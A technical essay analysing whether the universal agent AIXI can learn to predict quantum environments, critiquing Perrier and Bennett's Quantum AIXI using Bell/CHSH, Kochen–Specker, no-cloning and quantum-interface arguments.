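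But a result fixed in this way may depend on the current action and on everything the agent did before, so it need not be a property of the qubit alone. The other form of the mixture uses stochastic environments, where results aren't fixed in advance. Sunehag and Hutter treat beliefs over deterministic environments as equivalent to beliefs over a much larger class of stochastic ones. AIXI's predictions therefore don't depend on whether the random bits already exist.

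### Locality and non-contextuality

The environments in AIXI's class need not be local, although Perrier writes in *Quantum AIXI* that classical environments are "by their classical nature, local". Suppose an action sets two devices a thousand kilometres apart, and each device immediately displays the other's setting. If a cycle lasts one millisecond, signals travel faster than light in this environment. That is physically impossible, but a short program that swaps two symbols can compute the environment, so it belongs to the class and has a high weight.

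AIXI's class of environments is not restricted to local ones, so Perrier's argument from locality does not show that AIXI's prior gives zero probability to violations of Bell's inequalities. These inequalities limit the correlations that local theories with preset values can produce.

The chronological condition means only that an action "has no effect on observations made before it" (*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, 2010). It places no limit on how far or how fast an influence can travel.

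AIXI's definition also does not require non-contextuality. Suppose a device can measure property A together with either B or C. These are two different actions, AB and AC. Nothing in the definition connects their results, so an environment may always report A as 1 after AB and as 0 after AC. Quantum mechanics does not allow this, because the probability of each result for A must be the same in both cases. It is contextual in a weaker sense, in that the Kochen–Specker theorem rules out giving all measurements preset results that don't depend on what else is measured.

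Perrier and Bennett infer non-contextuality from the claim that the probabilities in $\nu$ are objective, but a probability can be objective and still depend on which measurements are made together. Perrier also argues that a classical history is not enough for learning in a contextual world, because a result's meaning depends on the whole measurement. However, the history includes the actions, so if each action specifies the whole measurement, the history records the context of every result.

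### Randomness, identity and separability

The other three items are partly right. AIXI needs ordinary probabilities, meaning numbers that are never negative and add up to at most one. The Born rule gives such probabilities for the results of any quantum measurement. AIXI's formula treats a chance of one half the same way whether or not it expresses ignorance of a hidden fact.

The weights on the hypotheses are different, because they express what the agent believes. Sunehag and Hutter derive such weights from rules for accepting bets. A rational agent accepts a bet it cannot lose, any positive multiple of an acceptable bet, and the sum of two acceptable bets. The rule about sums relies on the classical assumption that a single fact settles both bets. In their setting, that fact is which program generates the data.

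AIXI assumes that the agent keeps its identity over time, since it uses the same decision rule in every cycle, adds to one record and maximises one total reward. It assumes nothing about the agent's parts. AIXI also isn't strictly an algorithm, because no program computes it, and Hutter calls it more a theory or a formal definition. Perrier and Bennett's description suits its computable approximations better. They also acknowledge that qubits can have classical addresses, so a quantum computer can have distinguishable components too.

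For Perrier and Bennett, separability fails when the joint state of agent and environment is not a product of two separate states. The formula contains no joint state that could be a product or not. It does keep the agent's rule apart from the environment's, which Wyeth and Hutter make explicit with a mixture over pairs of policies and environments. In this "dualistic" mixture, a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ together have weight

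$$2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Suppose the shortest programs for the agent $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$ have 300 and 400 bits, and both contain the same 200-bit routine. The mixture gives the pair a weight of $2^{-700}$, although a joint program could store the routine once and need only about 500 bits. The mixture therefore treats the shared routine as a coincidence, which is a strong assumption if the agent is part of the same world as its environment.

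### Four kinds of channel

Perrier and Bennett describe agents and environments as registers, which are stores of information such as bits or qubits. A channel is a process that turns the state of one register into the state of another.

The state of a register is a density operator, a matrix that gives the probabilities for every possible measurement. A fair coin and a qubit in the state $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ have the density operators

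$$\rho_{\text{coin}}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho_{\text{qubit}}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the probabilities of 0 and 1, which are the same for the qubit and the coin. The off-diagonal entries affect the measurement probabilities after a Hadamard gate, which turns the qubit's state into a certain 0 but leaves the coin's state unchanged. A state is classical if all its off-diagonal entries are zero.

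With a classical or quantum input and a classical or quantum output, there are four kinds of channel. Perrier (2025), in *Hamiltonian Formalism for Comparing Quantum and Classical Intelligence*, has a toy model that includes an example of each:

- Classical to classical: the agent's sensor copies a bit that an outside device has already read from the environment.
- Classical to quantum: an action bit controls a laser pulse that rotates a qubit in the environment.
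- Quantum to classical: the agent reads a "pointer" qubit that has become entangled with the environment, and gets a plain 0 or 1.
- Quantum to quantum: the qubits that store a quantum agent's policy interact without being measured, so that superpositions survive.

Every channel inside AIXI has a classical input and a classical output. According to Perrier and Bennett, a classical agent in a quantum environment can only prepare quantum states from classical instructions and read back classical results. From the agent's side, these two steps together form a channel of the same kind. If action 0 leaves a fresh qubit in $|0\rangle$ and action 1 applies a Hadamard gate to it, a measurement gives 1 with probability 0 after action 0 and ½ after action 1. These probabilities are ordinary entries in a rule $\nu$.

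QAIXI keeps part of this classical interface. Its percepts are classical measurement results and rewards, and Perrier's glossary describes an action as a "classical label" for the operation the agent performs. But the agent's internal state can be quantum, and an operation can act on agent and environment together without producing a result. AIXI's formula cannot represent such a coherent exchange, because the exchange produces no percept to sum over or add to the history.

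### Quantum hardware and quantum algorithms

Perrier and Bennett also distinguish the hardware an agent runs on from the algorithm it follows. They abbreviate classical and quantum substrates as CS and QS, and classical and quantum artificial general intelligence as CAGI and QAGI.

| Hardware | Algorithm | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Classical | CS-CAGI | MC-AIXI-CTW playing Kuhn poker on an ordinary computer |
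| Classical | Quantum | CS-QAGI | A laptop simulating a ten-qubit agent by storing its 1,024 amplitudes |
| Quantum | Classical | QS-CAGI | A quantum computer that runs a classical planning program and uses only the states 0 and 1 |
| Quantum | Quantum | QS-QAGI | An agent that keeps its beliefs in entangled qubits and updates them without measuring them |

A classical computer can simulate a quantum algorithm, though this may take exponentially longer, and an agent running on quantum hardware may still use a classical algorithm. AIXI is a function from histories to actions, so any device that chose the same actions would carry out the same policy.

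Perrier and Bennett focus on quantum algorithms running on quantum hardware, where their argument about copying is strongest. A controlled-not gate can copy an ordinary bit, because it turns $|00\rangle$ into $|00\rangle$ and $|10\rangle$ into $|11\rangle$. If the first qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1, the same gate produces an entangled pair instead of two independent copies, and by the no-cloning theorem, no other operation can copy every unknown state. A quantum computer can therefore store and reread AIXI's history as long as the history consists of ordinary bits.

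## Can classical AIXI learn a quantum world?

Classical AIXI can learn to predict a quantum environment if the two exchange only classical symbols and a program can compute the probabilities of the percepts. The class of environments AIXI considers includes every environment of this kind, whatever its physics. Perrier disagrees, arguing from Bell's theorem that a classical prior excludes some quantum environments, and from the Kochen–Specker theorem that a classical history is not enough to learn from.

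### Percept probabilities from a quantum process

Suppose the environment is a finite quantum system with density operator $\rho_0$ before the first cycle. Each action $a$ selects an instrument, which describes both the possible results of a measurement and the state that each result leaves behind. An instrument has one map $\mathcal E^a_k$ for every result $k$. The map turns the density operator before the measurement into a new matrix, and the trace of that matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the probability of $k$. Applying the maps for a series of results one after another gives the probability of the whole series:

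$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\mathrm{Tr}\left[\mathcal E^{a_t}_{e_t}\circ\cdots\circ\mathcal E^{a_1}_{e_1}(\rho_0)\right].$$

Each percept here stands for the result it contains, and a computable rule derives the reward from the results. An action that only applies a gate has one possible result, which is blank.

This $\nu$ is chronological. One of the results must occur, so the maps of an instrument add up to a map that leaves the trace unchanged. Summing over the last percept therefore gives

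$$\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\nu(e_{1:t-1}\,\|\,a_{1:t-1})$$

for every choice of $a_t$. Whatever the agent measures next, the probabilities of the earlier results stay the same.

Suppose an agent can perform two actions on a qubit that starts in the state $|0\rangle$. Action Z measures the qubit directly, while action X applies a Hadamard gate, measures, and applies the gate again. If the agent starts with X, it gets 0 with probability ½, and that result leaves the qubit in the state $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. A second X would then give 0 with certainty, so the outcome sequences 00 and 01 have probabilities ½ and 0. If the second action is Z instead, each sequence has probability ¼. In both cases the two probabilities add up to ½, the probability that the first result is 0.

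The formula contains only additions and multiplications of finite matrices. If a program can compute their entries to any number of digits, it can also compute $\nu$, so $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class, which includes every computable chronological environment. Perrier uses the same probabilities in QAIXI, where the Bayesian weight of a quantum environment $Q$ depends on $\nu_Q$, the classical distribution that comes from measuring $Q$.

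### Simulation adds a constant number of bits

A program can also describe the environment as a quantum computation instead of listing matrices. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, defined a quantum computer with a finite processor and an unlimited memory, and each step changes only a finite part of that memory. Every function it can compute, a Turing machine can compute too. Bernstein and Vazirani (1997), in *Quantum Complexity Theory*, constructed an efficient universal machine of this type. They also proved that classical computers, given enough time, can solve every problem that quantum computers solve efficiently.

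Let $p$ be a program, written in ordinary bits, that makes such a machine produce the environment $\nu_Q$. A classical program for $\nu_Q$ then consists of $p$ and a simulator, which works out the amplitudes and adds up the resulting probabilities. The same simulator serves for every $p$. If it has $c$ bits, then

$$K(\nu_Q)\le\ell(p)+c,$$

so the total expected prediction error is at most $(\ell(p)+c)\ln2$.

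For a 1,000-bit quantum program and a 10,000-bit simulator, this bound is about 7,625, compared with 693 without the simulator. The simulator's length is added only once, like the constant from a change of universal machine. The simulation may take exponentially longer than the quantum process, but this does not lower the environment's weight, because $K$ does not count running time.

As in any environment, the bound covers only the history that actually happens. It also covers only percepts, which an agent can predict without knowing the quantum state behind them. For example, an agent that gets a fresh qubit in each cycle and always chooses Z cannot tell the state $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ from a fair coin toss, but it still predicts correctly. Choosing X would reveal the difference, but AIXI may never try it if its prior makes X look unattractive.

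Perrier objects that each Bayesian update needs fresh copies of the state before the measurement, which the no-cloning theorem forbids. But the agent only needs the probability of the result under each hypothesis, and each hypothesis is a program it can run repeatedly. The agent still cannot find out how the real qubit would have responded to a different action, but a classical agent faces the same problem when its action breaks a machine.

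### Uncomputable amplitudes and rounding errors

The argument so far requires computable amplitudes. Catt and Hutter report a 1997 result by Leonard Adleman and colleagues that quantum Turing machines with unrestricted complex amplitudes can solve some problems at every level of uncomputability. For example, the digits of a rotation angle could encode answers to the halting problem, and repeated measurements would gradually reveal them. A coin with an uncomputable bias could carry the same information, so this is not specific to quantum mechanics.

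Rounding the amplitudes does little harm. Gates preserve the distance between two states, so the total error is at most the sum of the rounding errors from each step. Keeping the error in each step below $10^{-8}$, which takes about 27 bits of precision, keeps the total below 1 percent over a million steps. Bernstein and Vazirani prove that the required number of bits grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

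For every lifetime, AIXI's class therefore contains a close substitute for the true environment, whose program length grows only logarithmically with the lifetime. If the environment depends on finitely many uncomputable amplitudes, AIXI's total prediction error may grow without limit, but its average error per cycle tends to zero. Similarly, Deutsch notes that a Turing machine with a source of random bits can approximate a quantum computer's uncomputable probabilities as closely as one likes, but cannot match them exactly.

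An approximation with a fixed error is less useful. Perrier's definition of quantum complexity allows any program that approximates $Q$ to within a fixed $\varepsilon$. The simulator reproduces that program's environment, which may differ from $Q$ in every cycle. A relative entropy of 0.01 per cycle between the two adds up to 10,000 over a million cycles.

### The CHSH game

John Bell proved in 1964 that some quantum correlations between distant systems have no local explanation. The standard illustration is the CHSH game, which takes its name from John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. A referee sends a random bit $x$ to Alice and an independent random bit $y$ to Bob. Alice answers with a bit $u$ and Bob with a bit $v$. They win if their answers are equal, except when both questions are 1, in which case they win if their answers differ. In symbols, they need

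$$u\oplus v=xy,$$

where $u\oplus v$ is 0 for equal bits and 1 for different ones. Alice and Bob can agree on a plan beforehand, but cannot communicate after they receive their questions.

A plan without randomness consists of four answers, $u_0$ and $u_1$ for Alice's two possible questions and $v_0$ and $v_1$ for Bob's. To win every time, Alice and Bob would need $u_0=v_0$, $u_0=v_1$, $u_1=v_0$ and $u_1\ne v_1$. The three equations make all four answers equal, which contradicts the inequality. Every plan therefore loses for at least one of the four pairs of questions, so the best possible success rate is 75 percent, which Alice and Bob reach by always answering 0. Sharing random numbers does not help, because the numbers can only select one of these plans.

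They can do better if each holds one qubit of the entangled pair $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$. A measurement at angle $\theta$ gives 0 for the state $\cos\theta|0\rangle+\sin\theta|1\rangle$ and 1 for the state perpendicular to it. If Alice measures at angle $\alpha$ and Bob at angle $\beta$, their results agree with probability $\cos^2(\alpha-\beta)$. Suppose Alice uses 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, while Bob uses 22.5° and −22.5°. The angles differ by 22.5° for three of the pairs of questions, and by 67.5° when both questions are 1. In every case, Alice and Bob win with probability

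$$\cos^2 22.5^\circ=\frac{2+\sqrt2}{4}\approx85.4\%.$$

Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum strategy does better. Experiments have exceeded the classical limit, including one in 2015 with electron spins 1.3 kilometres apart. The effect does not let Alice and Bob send each other messages, because each player's results look like fair coin tosses whatever the other measures.

### A program that sees both settings

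Perrier claims that AIXI's prior gives zero probability to correlations of this kind, and that AIXI could therefore never predict or achieve the quantum success rate. In the accompanying example, Alice and Bob are separate components of one agent. A single action contains both measurement settings, and a single percept contains both results and the reward.

An environment in AIXI's class reads the whole action, so the following program belongs to the class:

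1. Read the settings $x$ and $y$ from the action.
2. Toss a fair coin to get Alice's result $u$.
3. With probability $(2+\sqrt2)/4$, choose Bob's result $v$ so that they win. Otherwise choose the other value.

It gives exactly the quantum probabilities:

| Settings | $uv=00$ | $uv=11$ | $uv=01$ | $uv=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ not both 1 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| $x=y=1$ | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.427 |

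If the program has 300 bits, its prior weight is about $2^{-300}$, so the total prediction error is at most 208. Bell's theorem covers only local models, in which neither result may depend on the other side's setting. It does not exclude this program, because $v$ depends on $x$.

Perrier also states the claim more narrowly, saying that a classical prior gives zero mass to each "Bell-violating local hypothesis". That is true of every prior, because by Bell's theorem there are no such hypotheses. The zero mass doesn't stop AIXI from learning the correlations, because some of AIXI's environments are nonlocal.

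The agent can also distinguish the hypotheses fairly quickly. If it uses all four pairs of settings equally often, each round gives on average about 0.046 bits of evidence for the program above over the best local model. If the program is 100 bits longer than the local model, the evidence offsets the extra length after roughly 2,200 rounds.

AIXI's class of environments includes correlations stronger than quantum mechanics allows. A shorter program always chooses $v$ so that Alice and Bob win every round, and a single loss rules it out. QAIXI's class also contains this environment, since a quantum computer can run the same program.

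Bell's theorem limits what separated classical machines can do. If one agent receives only $x$, a distant one receives only $y$, and they exchange no signals and share no entangled qubits, they cannot win the CHSH game more than 75 percent of the time. An AIXI agent whose actions control measurements on real entangled pairs can exceed this limit by learning which measurement settings to use, because the environment supplies the correlations.

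This distinction also explains a remark by Deutsch that seems to contradict the simulation argument. He writes that no classical system can even approximately simulate the correlations of an entangled pair. In his example, a quantum computer outputs two qubits one at a time, and the user measures each with separate equipment. The computer receives no information about which measurement the user chose for the first qubit, so a classical replacement could not adjust the second output to it. With a classical interface, the agent must send its choice of measurement to the environment, so the program can use the first choice when it computes the second result.

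Perrier adds that Bell correlations break the conditional independence that convergence proofs assume. But the classical proof doesn't assume this independence, and here both measurement results belong to the same percept.

### Kochen–Specker and the choice of context

The Kochen–Specker theorem of 1967 also applies to measurements on a single system with at least three perfectly distinguishable states. It requires that exactly one answer be yes in any set of compatible yes-or-no measurements that covers every possibility. Under that condition, the theorem shows that the answers to all possible measurements can't be preset so that each stays the same whatever else the agent measures with it.

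The Peres–Mermin square is a small example that uses nine measurements on two qubits. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. Z is the ordinary measurement, with 0 recorded as +1 and 1 as −1. X is the same measurement after a Hadamard gate, and Y is a third type. An entry with two letters, such as XZ, gives only the product of an X result for the first qubit and a Z result for the second.

| | | | Product of the row |
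|---|---|---|---|
| X on the first qubit | X on the second qubit | XX | +1 |
| Z on the second qubit | Z on the first qubit | ZZ | +1 |
| XZ | ZX | YY | +1 |
| **Product of the column:** +1 | +1 | −1 | |

The agent can measure the three entries of any row or column together, and quantum mechanics then fixes the product of the results as shown. If each entry had a single result fixed in advance, the product of all nine would be +1 when multiplied by rows and −1 when multiplied by columns, which is impossible. So if the results do exist in advance, at least one must depend on whether the agent measures its row or its column. The set of measurements the agent makes together is called the context.

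For AIXI, this is an environment with six actions, one for each row and each column. If each cycle supplies a fresh pair of qubits in a completely random state, the four combinations of signs that have the right product are equally likely. A short program can toss two coins for the first two signs and choose the third to make the product right. For other states, a program can compute the probabilities from the density operator.

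Even a deterministic program can do this if its random bits are fixed in advance. It needs three results for each of the six actions, or 18 entries. The two entries for YY may differ. The contradiction arises only for a table of nine results that don't depend on the action.

Perrier's corollary to the theorem concerns projectors, the operators that represent yes-or-no measurements. Projectors commute if the agent can measure them together. The corollary applies to any environment with a set of projectors for which preset answers are impossible. It claims that no quantum Turing machine can output, for every sequence of actions, a family of commuting projectors that gives the correct probabilities of all percepts.

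The proof considers a sequence of actions that makes the agent measure every projector in the set in the final cycle. Each projector then has one result, and exactly one result in each context is 1, which the Kochen–Specker theorem forbids.

However, quantum mechanics does not allow this final action, because the set contains incompatible measurements. In the square, for instance, the agent cannot measure X and Z on the first qubit together. If it measures one after the other, the state can change in between, and a repeated measurement of YY may give a different result. The proof thus treats the results of incompatible measurements as a single assignment of values, which the theorem rules out.

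If each action specifies one context instead, the corollary is false as stated, even for a single cycle. The projectors in that context commute and give the right probabilities, so the machine can output those projectors. If the same commuting projectors had to work for all contexts, the corollary would be true, but it would only restate the Kochen–Specker theorem. AIXI's environments need not meet that requirement, because $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ may depend on the context that $a_t$ specifies.

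Perrier also concludes that the agent must update its beliefs on "the entire future instrument schedule". But later measurements do not change the probabilities of earlier results, as the sum over the last percept shows. In an appendix, Perrier allows that the current measurement may be enough, and AIXI's formula already includes it as $a_t$. The theorem excludes a set of preset results, but not a single mixture that gives fixed probabilities to all quantum experiments. The Born rule gives such probabilities for any given state.

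An action need not specify the full context. Suppose the agent asks only for YY, and the apparatus also measures the rest of either the row or the column without revealing which. The probability of each YY result is the same in both cases. The hidden choice can affect later results, but a program can average over it like any other unknown fact.

### Is every physical source computable?

The simulation argument covers every quantum environment that a program can compute. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, argues that this includes every physical source in the observable universe, so that Solomonoff induction is complete for physics. He gives three main reasons:

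- A finite list of numbers describes the state of a finite quantum system, and the system's evolution keeps it computable.
- A universal quantum computer can simulate any local quantum system, and a Turing machine can simulate the quantum computer.
- The Bekenstein bound limits the entropy of any system with finite size and energy.

Özkural adds that it makes no difference whether quantum randomness is real, because the universal mixture includes random sources. He considers the convergence theorem "physically proven" for all such systems.

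The list of numbers and the Bekenstein bound do not establish this much, because a description that uses finitely many real numbers may still be uncomputable. A qubit has an entropy of at most one bit, but its amplitudes can take a continuum of values, almost all of them uncomputable. Özkural replies that a random real number contains infinite information and so would violate the Bekenstein bound, but the bound limits how many states one can reliably distinguish, not how many digits a probability has. A coin, for example, has an entropy of at most one bit even if its bias is uncomputable.

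A finite bound can also be too large to be useful. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of 10 centimetres, the Bekenstein bound is about $2.6\times10^{42}$ bits. Induction could in principle converge for a source that takes that many bits to describe, but the error bound would not guarantee accurate predictions within any realistic lifetime.

The argument from quantum simulation is stronger, but it relies on known physics. Deutsch treats the claim that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system as an empirical principle. He shows that quantum theory is compatible with it, but leaves open whether it holds in nature until physicists better understand the universe's state space and dynamics. The rounding argument requires weaker assumptions. For a finite quantum system with finitely many parameters, AIXI's average prediction error tends to zero even if some of the parameters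 are uncomputable.

### What the argument leaves out

None of this makes AIXI practical. A computable agent has to finish its simulation before it acts, so the simulation's running time matters, even though $K$ does not include it.

The formula for $\nu$ also assumes a classical interface. If the agent could take a qubit from the environment, store it unmeasured and later return it, the probabilities of future percepts would depend on what happened to the qubit inside the agent, which is not part of the history.

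Finally, $\rho_0$ describes the environment without the agent. The simulation argument shows how AIXI could predict a quantum system from outside, but not how it could be part of one. Özkural argues that physics rules out hypercomputers, machines that compute what no Turing machine can. An exact AIXI would be a hypercomputer. If he is right, AIXI could learn to predict any source in our universe but could not physically exist in it.

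## What changes when agent and environment exchange quantum states?

An agent with a coherent interface to its environment can store quantum states it receives, operate on them and send them back without measuring them. AIXI's formula cannot represent this exchange, although it can represent measurements that disturb the measured system, which people often describe as a break with the classical picture too.

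### One qubit, measured three times

Suppose an agent can again perform the actions Z and X on a qubit, where Z measures it directly and X measures it between two Hadamard gates. Barry, Barry and Aaronson (2014), in *Quantum POMDPs*, describe each possible result $k$ of an action by a Kraus matrix $K_k$. If the density operator is $\rho$, the probability of the result and the state it leaves behind are

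$$\Pr(k)=\mathrm{Tr}(K_k\rho K_k^\dagger),\qquad \rho'=\frac{K_k\rho K_k^\dagger}{\Pr(k)}.$$

The dagger means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates, which changes nothing for the matrices in this example:

$$K^Z_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad K^Z_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad K^X_0=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad K^X_1=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

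The agent measures Z and gets 0, so the density operator is now $K^Z_0$ itself. A second Z measurement would give 0 with certainty. The agent measures X instead, which gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the result is 0, the new density operator is $K^X_0$. When the agent then measures Z again, 0 and 1 are equally likely because the X measurement has erased the earlier result.

This happens even if nobody reads the result of X. The sum of the matrices $K_k\rho K_k^\dagger$ over all results describes an unread measurement. The instrument then becomes a channel, which has an output state but no result. Here the output is the density operator of a fair coin, so the result of the last Z measurement is still random.

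A classical program in AIXI's class can reproduce every sequence of Z and X results. It stores the last action and its result, repeats that result if the agent repeats the action, and picks either result with equal probability if the agent switches. Perrier counts disturbance among the difficulties for quantum induction because it makes later percepts depend on the whole history, but AIXI already allows for that.

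### The QAIXI cycle

Perrier's agent has a quantum register A for its memory, and its environment has a register E. A density operator $\rho_{AE}$ describes their joint state. One cycle has up to four steps:

1. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, which is either a unitary operation (a gate or a series of gates) or an instrument.
2. A unitary operation acts on E alone or on A and E together. It can create entanglement between them, and it produces no result.
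3. An instrument measures E and produces a classical result $k$, which becomes the observation $o_t$. A classical function then computes the reward $r_t$.
4. The agent updates its memory with a channel that may depend on the action, the result and the reward.

Unlike AIXI's, the reward function here may take the agent's internal state as an input as well as the observation. If that state is quantum and unknown, the agent would have to measure it before a classical function could use it.

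Perrier defines the value of a policy in a quantum environment as its expected discounted reward, given the joint state. QAIXI averages this value over environments, using the weights from its quantum prior, and chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\sum_k p_t(k\mid a)\Bigl[r_t(k)+\gamma V\bigl(\rho_{AE}^{(t)}(k)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\rho_{AE}^{(t)}(k)$ is the joint state after result $k$. This is the quantum Bellman equation, which averages over results and maximises over actions, like AIXI's recursion.

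For example, suppose the qubit starts in the state $|0\rangle$ and the agent earns 1 whenever Z gives 1, over three cycles without discounting. If the agent always chooses Z, it earns nothing. If it starts with X, the next Z gives 1 with probability ½, and another Z repeats that result, so the expected total is $\tfrac12\cdot2=1$, which is the best it can do. AIXI's recursion gives the same plan and value for the classical program above.

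The agreement holds whenever the agent starts from a known state and knows which operations and results have followed. The history then determines the density operator, so $V(\rho)$ is a function of the history, as in AIXI. But QAIXI's equation takes the true joint state as input, and an agent that is still learning about its environment doesn't know this state. To use the equation, it would have to substitute its own estimate.

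### When memory and world are correlated

The equation also rests on a simplification. In the main text of *Quantum AIXI*, the joint state after a measurement is the agent's old state combined with the environment's new one:

$$\rho_{AE}^{(t)}=\rho_A^{(t-1)}\otimes\rho_{E}^{(t)}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that each register has its own state and that the registers are uncorrelated. Perrier says that this assumes no entanglement, and gives a general formula in an appendix. However, he derives the quantum Bellman equation under this assumption and leaves a detailed treatment of entanglement to later work.

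Without the assumption, the simplified formula can fail. Suppose the agent's memory holds one qubit of the entangled pair $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and the environment holds the other. If the agent measures Z on the environment's qubit and gets 0, the memory qubit is then in the state $|0\rangle$, although nothing has acted on it directly. The simplified formula leaves the memory qubit in its earlier state, an equal mixture of $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, so it wrongly predicts that a Z measurement of the memory could still give 1.

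The same error occurs with ordinary correlation. If a coin toss has set both qubits to 0 or both to 1, finding 0 in the environment means the memory is also 0. So the formula requires independent registers, not just unentangled ones. The probability of the result $k$ is correct in every case, because it depends only on the environment's part of the joint state. The error affects later cycles, when the agent uses its memory.

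### Why a quantum history needs a tester

*Framework for learning agents in quantum environments* (Dunjko, Taylor and Briegel, 2015) describes a quantum interaction between agent and environment using three registers: the agent's memory, the environment's memory, and a shared register C for messages. Each action and each percept is one of a set of orthogonal basis states of C. The agent and environment take turns, with the agent applying a quantum channel to its memory and C, and the environment applying one to C and its own memory.

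If C always holds a single basis state, or a random choice of one, the sequence of messages is an ordinary history. But the agent may also put two levers into superposition:

$$\frac{|1\rangle+|2\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

If the agent's action is a superposition of pulling different levers, there is no fact about which lever it pulled, and the environment's response may be in superposition too. This is a problem for any theory of learning, because measures of success, such as the probability of a reward in cycle $t$, are functions of the history of actions and responses.

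Dunjko and colleagues solve the problem by adding a third party, the tester, which acts on C and its own register after every message. Its operation may depend on the message but must leave every basis state of C unchanged. A classical tester copies each basis state into its own register, which then contains the history.

Copying the messages can change the interaction. Suppose the environment returns the two-lever state untouched and the agent applies a Hadamard gate to it, treating levers 1 and 2 as the qubit states $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. A measurement then gives lever 1 with certainty. With a classical tester, the state before the gate is

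$$\frac{|1\rangle|1\rangle_T+|2\rangle|2\rangle_T}{\sqrt2},$$

where $T$ marks the tester's register. C is now entangled with the record, so each lever comes up half the time. Dunjko and colleagues prove that a classical tester leaves the interaction undisturbed exactly when the interaction was already classical.

They also prove that whenever a classical tester records the interaction, some classical agent and classical environment produce the same distribution of histories. The proof adds a second classical tester, which doesn't change what the first one records. Ignoring the second tester's record removes every superposition from C, which leaves a classical interaction. The theorem doesn't limit the classical agent's computing time, and that agent may need exponentially longer to choose the same actions.

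A sporadic tester allows for quantum effects by letting agent and environment interact unobserved for a while, then recording every message after that. The unobserved, coherent phase can therefore improve the agent's later score, but it adds no entries to the history.

QAIXI has no tester. Perrier calls a history "an operator-valued stochastic process", but QAIXI computes its Bayesian weights from an ordinary list of actions and percepts. The agent's own instruments produce this list, which gains no percepts between measurements.

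### A classical controller in a quantum laboratory

Since QAIXI's actions have classical labels, an ordinary computer could issue them as commands to laboratory equipment. One command might apply gate 7 to both registers, and another might measure E with instrument 3. For the computer, A and E together are the environment. The trace formula for a quantum environment behind a classical interface still gives the percept probabilities if the joint state $\rho_{AE}$ replaces $\rho_0$ and the maps act on both registers and include the memory updates. The result is again a chronological environment, and AIXI's class contains it if a program can compute the matrices. The formula allows any amount of entanglement between A and E. An AIXI that controls the same equipment therefore has the same commands to choose from and can learn to predict everything QAIXI observes.

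The quantum equipment still matters. Suppose the environment takes in a qubit, performs one of four equally likely operations on it, and returns it. It may do nothing, swap $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, reverse the sign of $|1\rangle$, or do both. The agent earns a reward if it names the operation after one try. If it sends a qubit that is not entangled with anything, it succeeds at most half the time, because a returning qubit has only two perfectly distinguishable states. If it sends one qubit of the pair $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and keeps the other, the four operations produce

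$$\frac{|00\rangle+|11\rangle}{\sqrt2},\quad \frac{|01\rangle+|10\rangle}{\sqrt2},\quad \frac{|00\rangle-|11\rangle}{\sqrt2},\quad \frac{|01\rangle-|10\rangle}{\sqrt2},$$

up to an overall sign that no measurement can detect. These states are perpendicular, so a joint measurement of both qubits identifies the operation every time. A classical computer can run this procedure with three commands, but only if it has a quantum memory to command.

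Whether QAIXI goes beyond AIXI then depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. If the agent is the computer that issues the commands, QAIXI is the same kind of agent as AIXI with a different prior. If the agent includes its quantum memory, AIXI's definition of a policy as a function from histories to actions no longer fits, because two such agents with the same history may hold different quantum states and act differently.

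Superposed actions also fall outside AIXI's definition. Hamann, Dunjko and Wölk (2020), in *Quantum-accessible reinforcement learning beyond strictly epochal environments*, consider an agent that submits all possible action sequences in equal superposition. With two actions and ten cycles, there are 1,024 sequences. The environment reverses the sign of every sequence that earns enough reward. Measuring immediately would not reveal the signs, but further gates can use them to make a winning sequence more likely to be measured. The known quantum speed-ups in exploration are based on this effect. AIXI's formula applies again if the whole superposition is treated as a single command, but the history then records only that command and not which actions the agent took.

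The environment has to cooperate in all this. A real machine usually keeps some trace of which lever the agent pulled, such as a coin missing from its store. The two-lever state then becomes

$$\frac{|1\rangle|\text{trace 1}\rangle+|2\rangle|\text{trace 2}\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

If the traces are perfectly distinguishable and stay with the machine, the agent gets the equivalent of a coin toss, just as under a classical tester. Hamann and colleagues avoid this by considering tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps and by assuming that, at the end of each round, the environment reversibly erases its memory or hands it to the agent. According to *Advances in Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (Dunjko, Taylor and Briegel, 2017), standard environments don't meet such conditions because they absorb the agent's actions and don't return them.

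A classical description of an environment also does not determine whether coherent access helps. Dunjko and colleagues point out that adding a measurement of C before and after each operation of any environment leaves its behaviour towards classical agents unchanged but removes any advantage for a quantum agent.

### What no-cloning forbids

A short calculation proves the no-cloning theorem. Suppose a unitary operation could copy two states $|\phi\rangle$ and $|\psi\rangle$ into a blank register. Before copying, their overlap is $s=\langle\phi|\psi\rangle$, which is 1 for identical states and 0 for perpendicular ones. Afterwards each state appears twice, so the overlap is $s^2$. Unitary operations preserve overlap, so $s=s^2$, which holds only if $s$ is 0 or 1. For $|0\rangle$ and $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$, $s$ is about 0.71 and $s^2$ is 0.5, so no operation can copy both.

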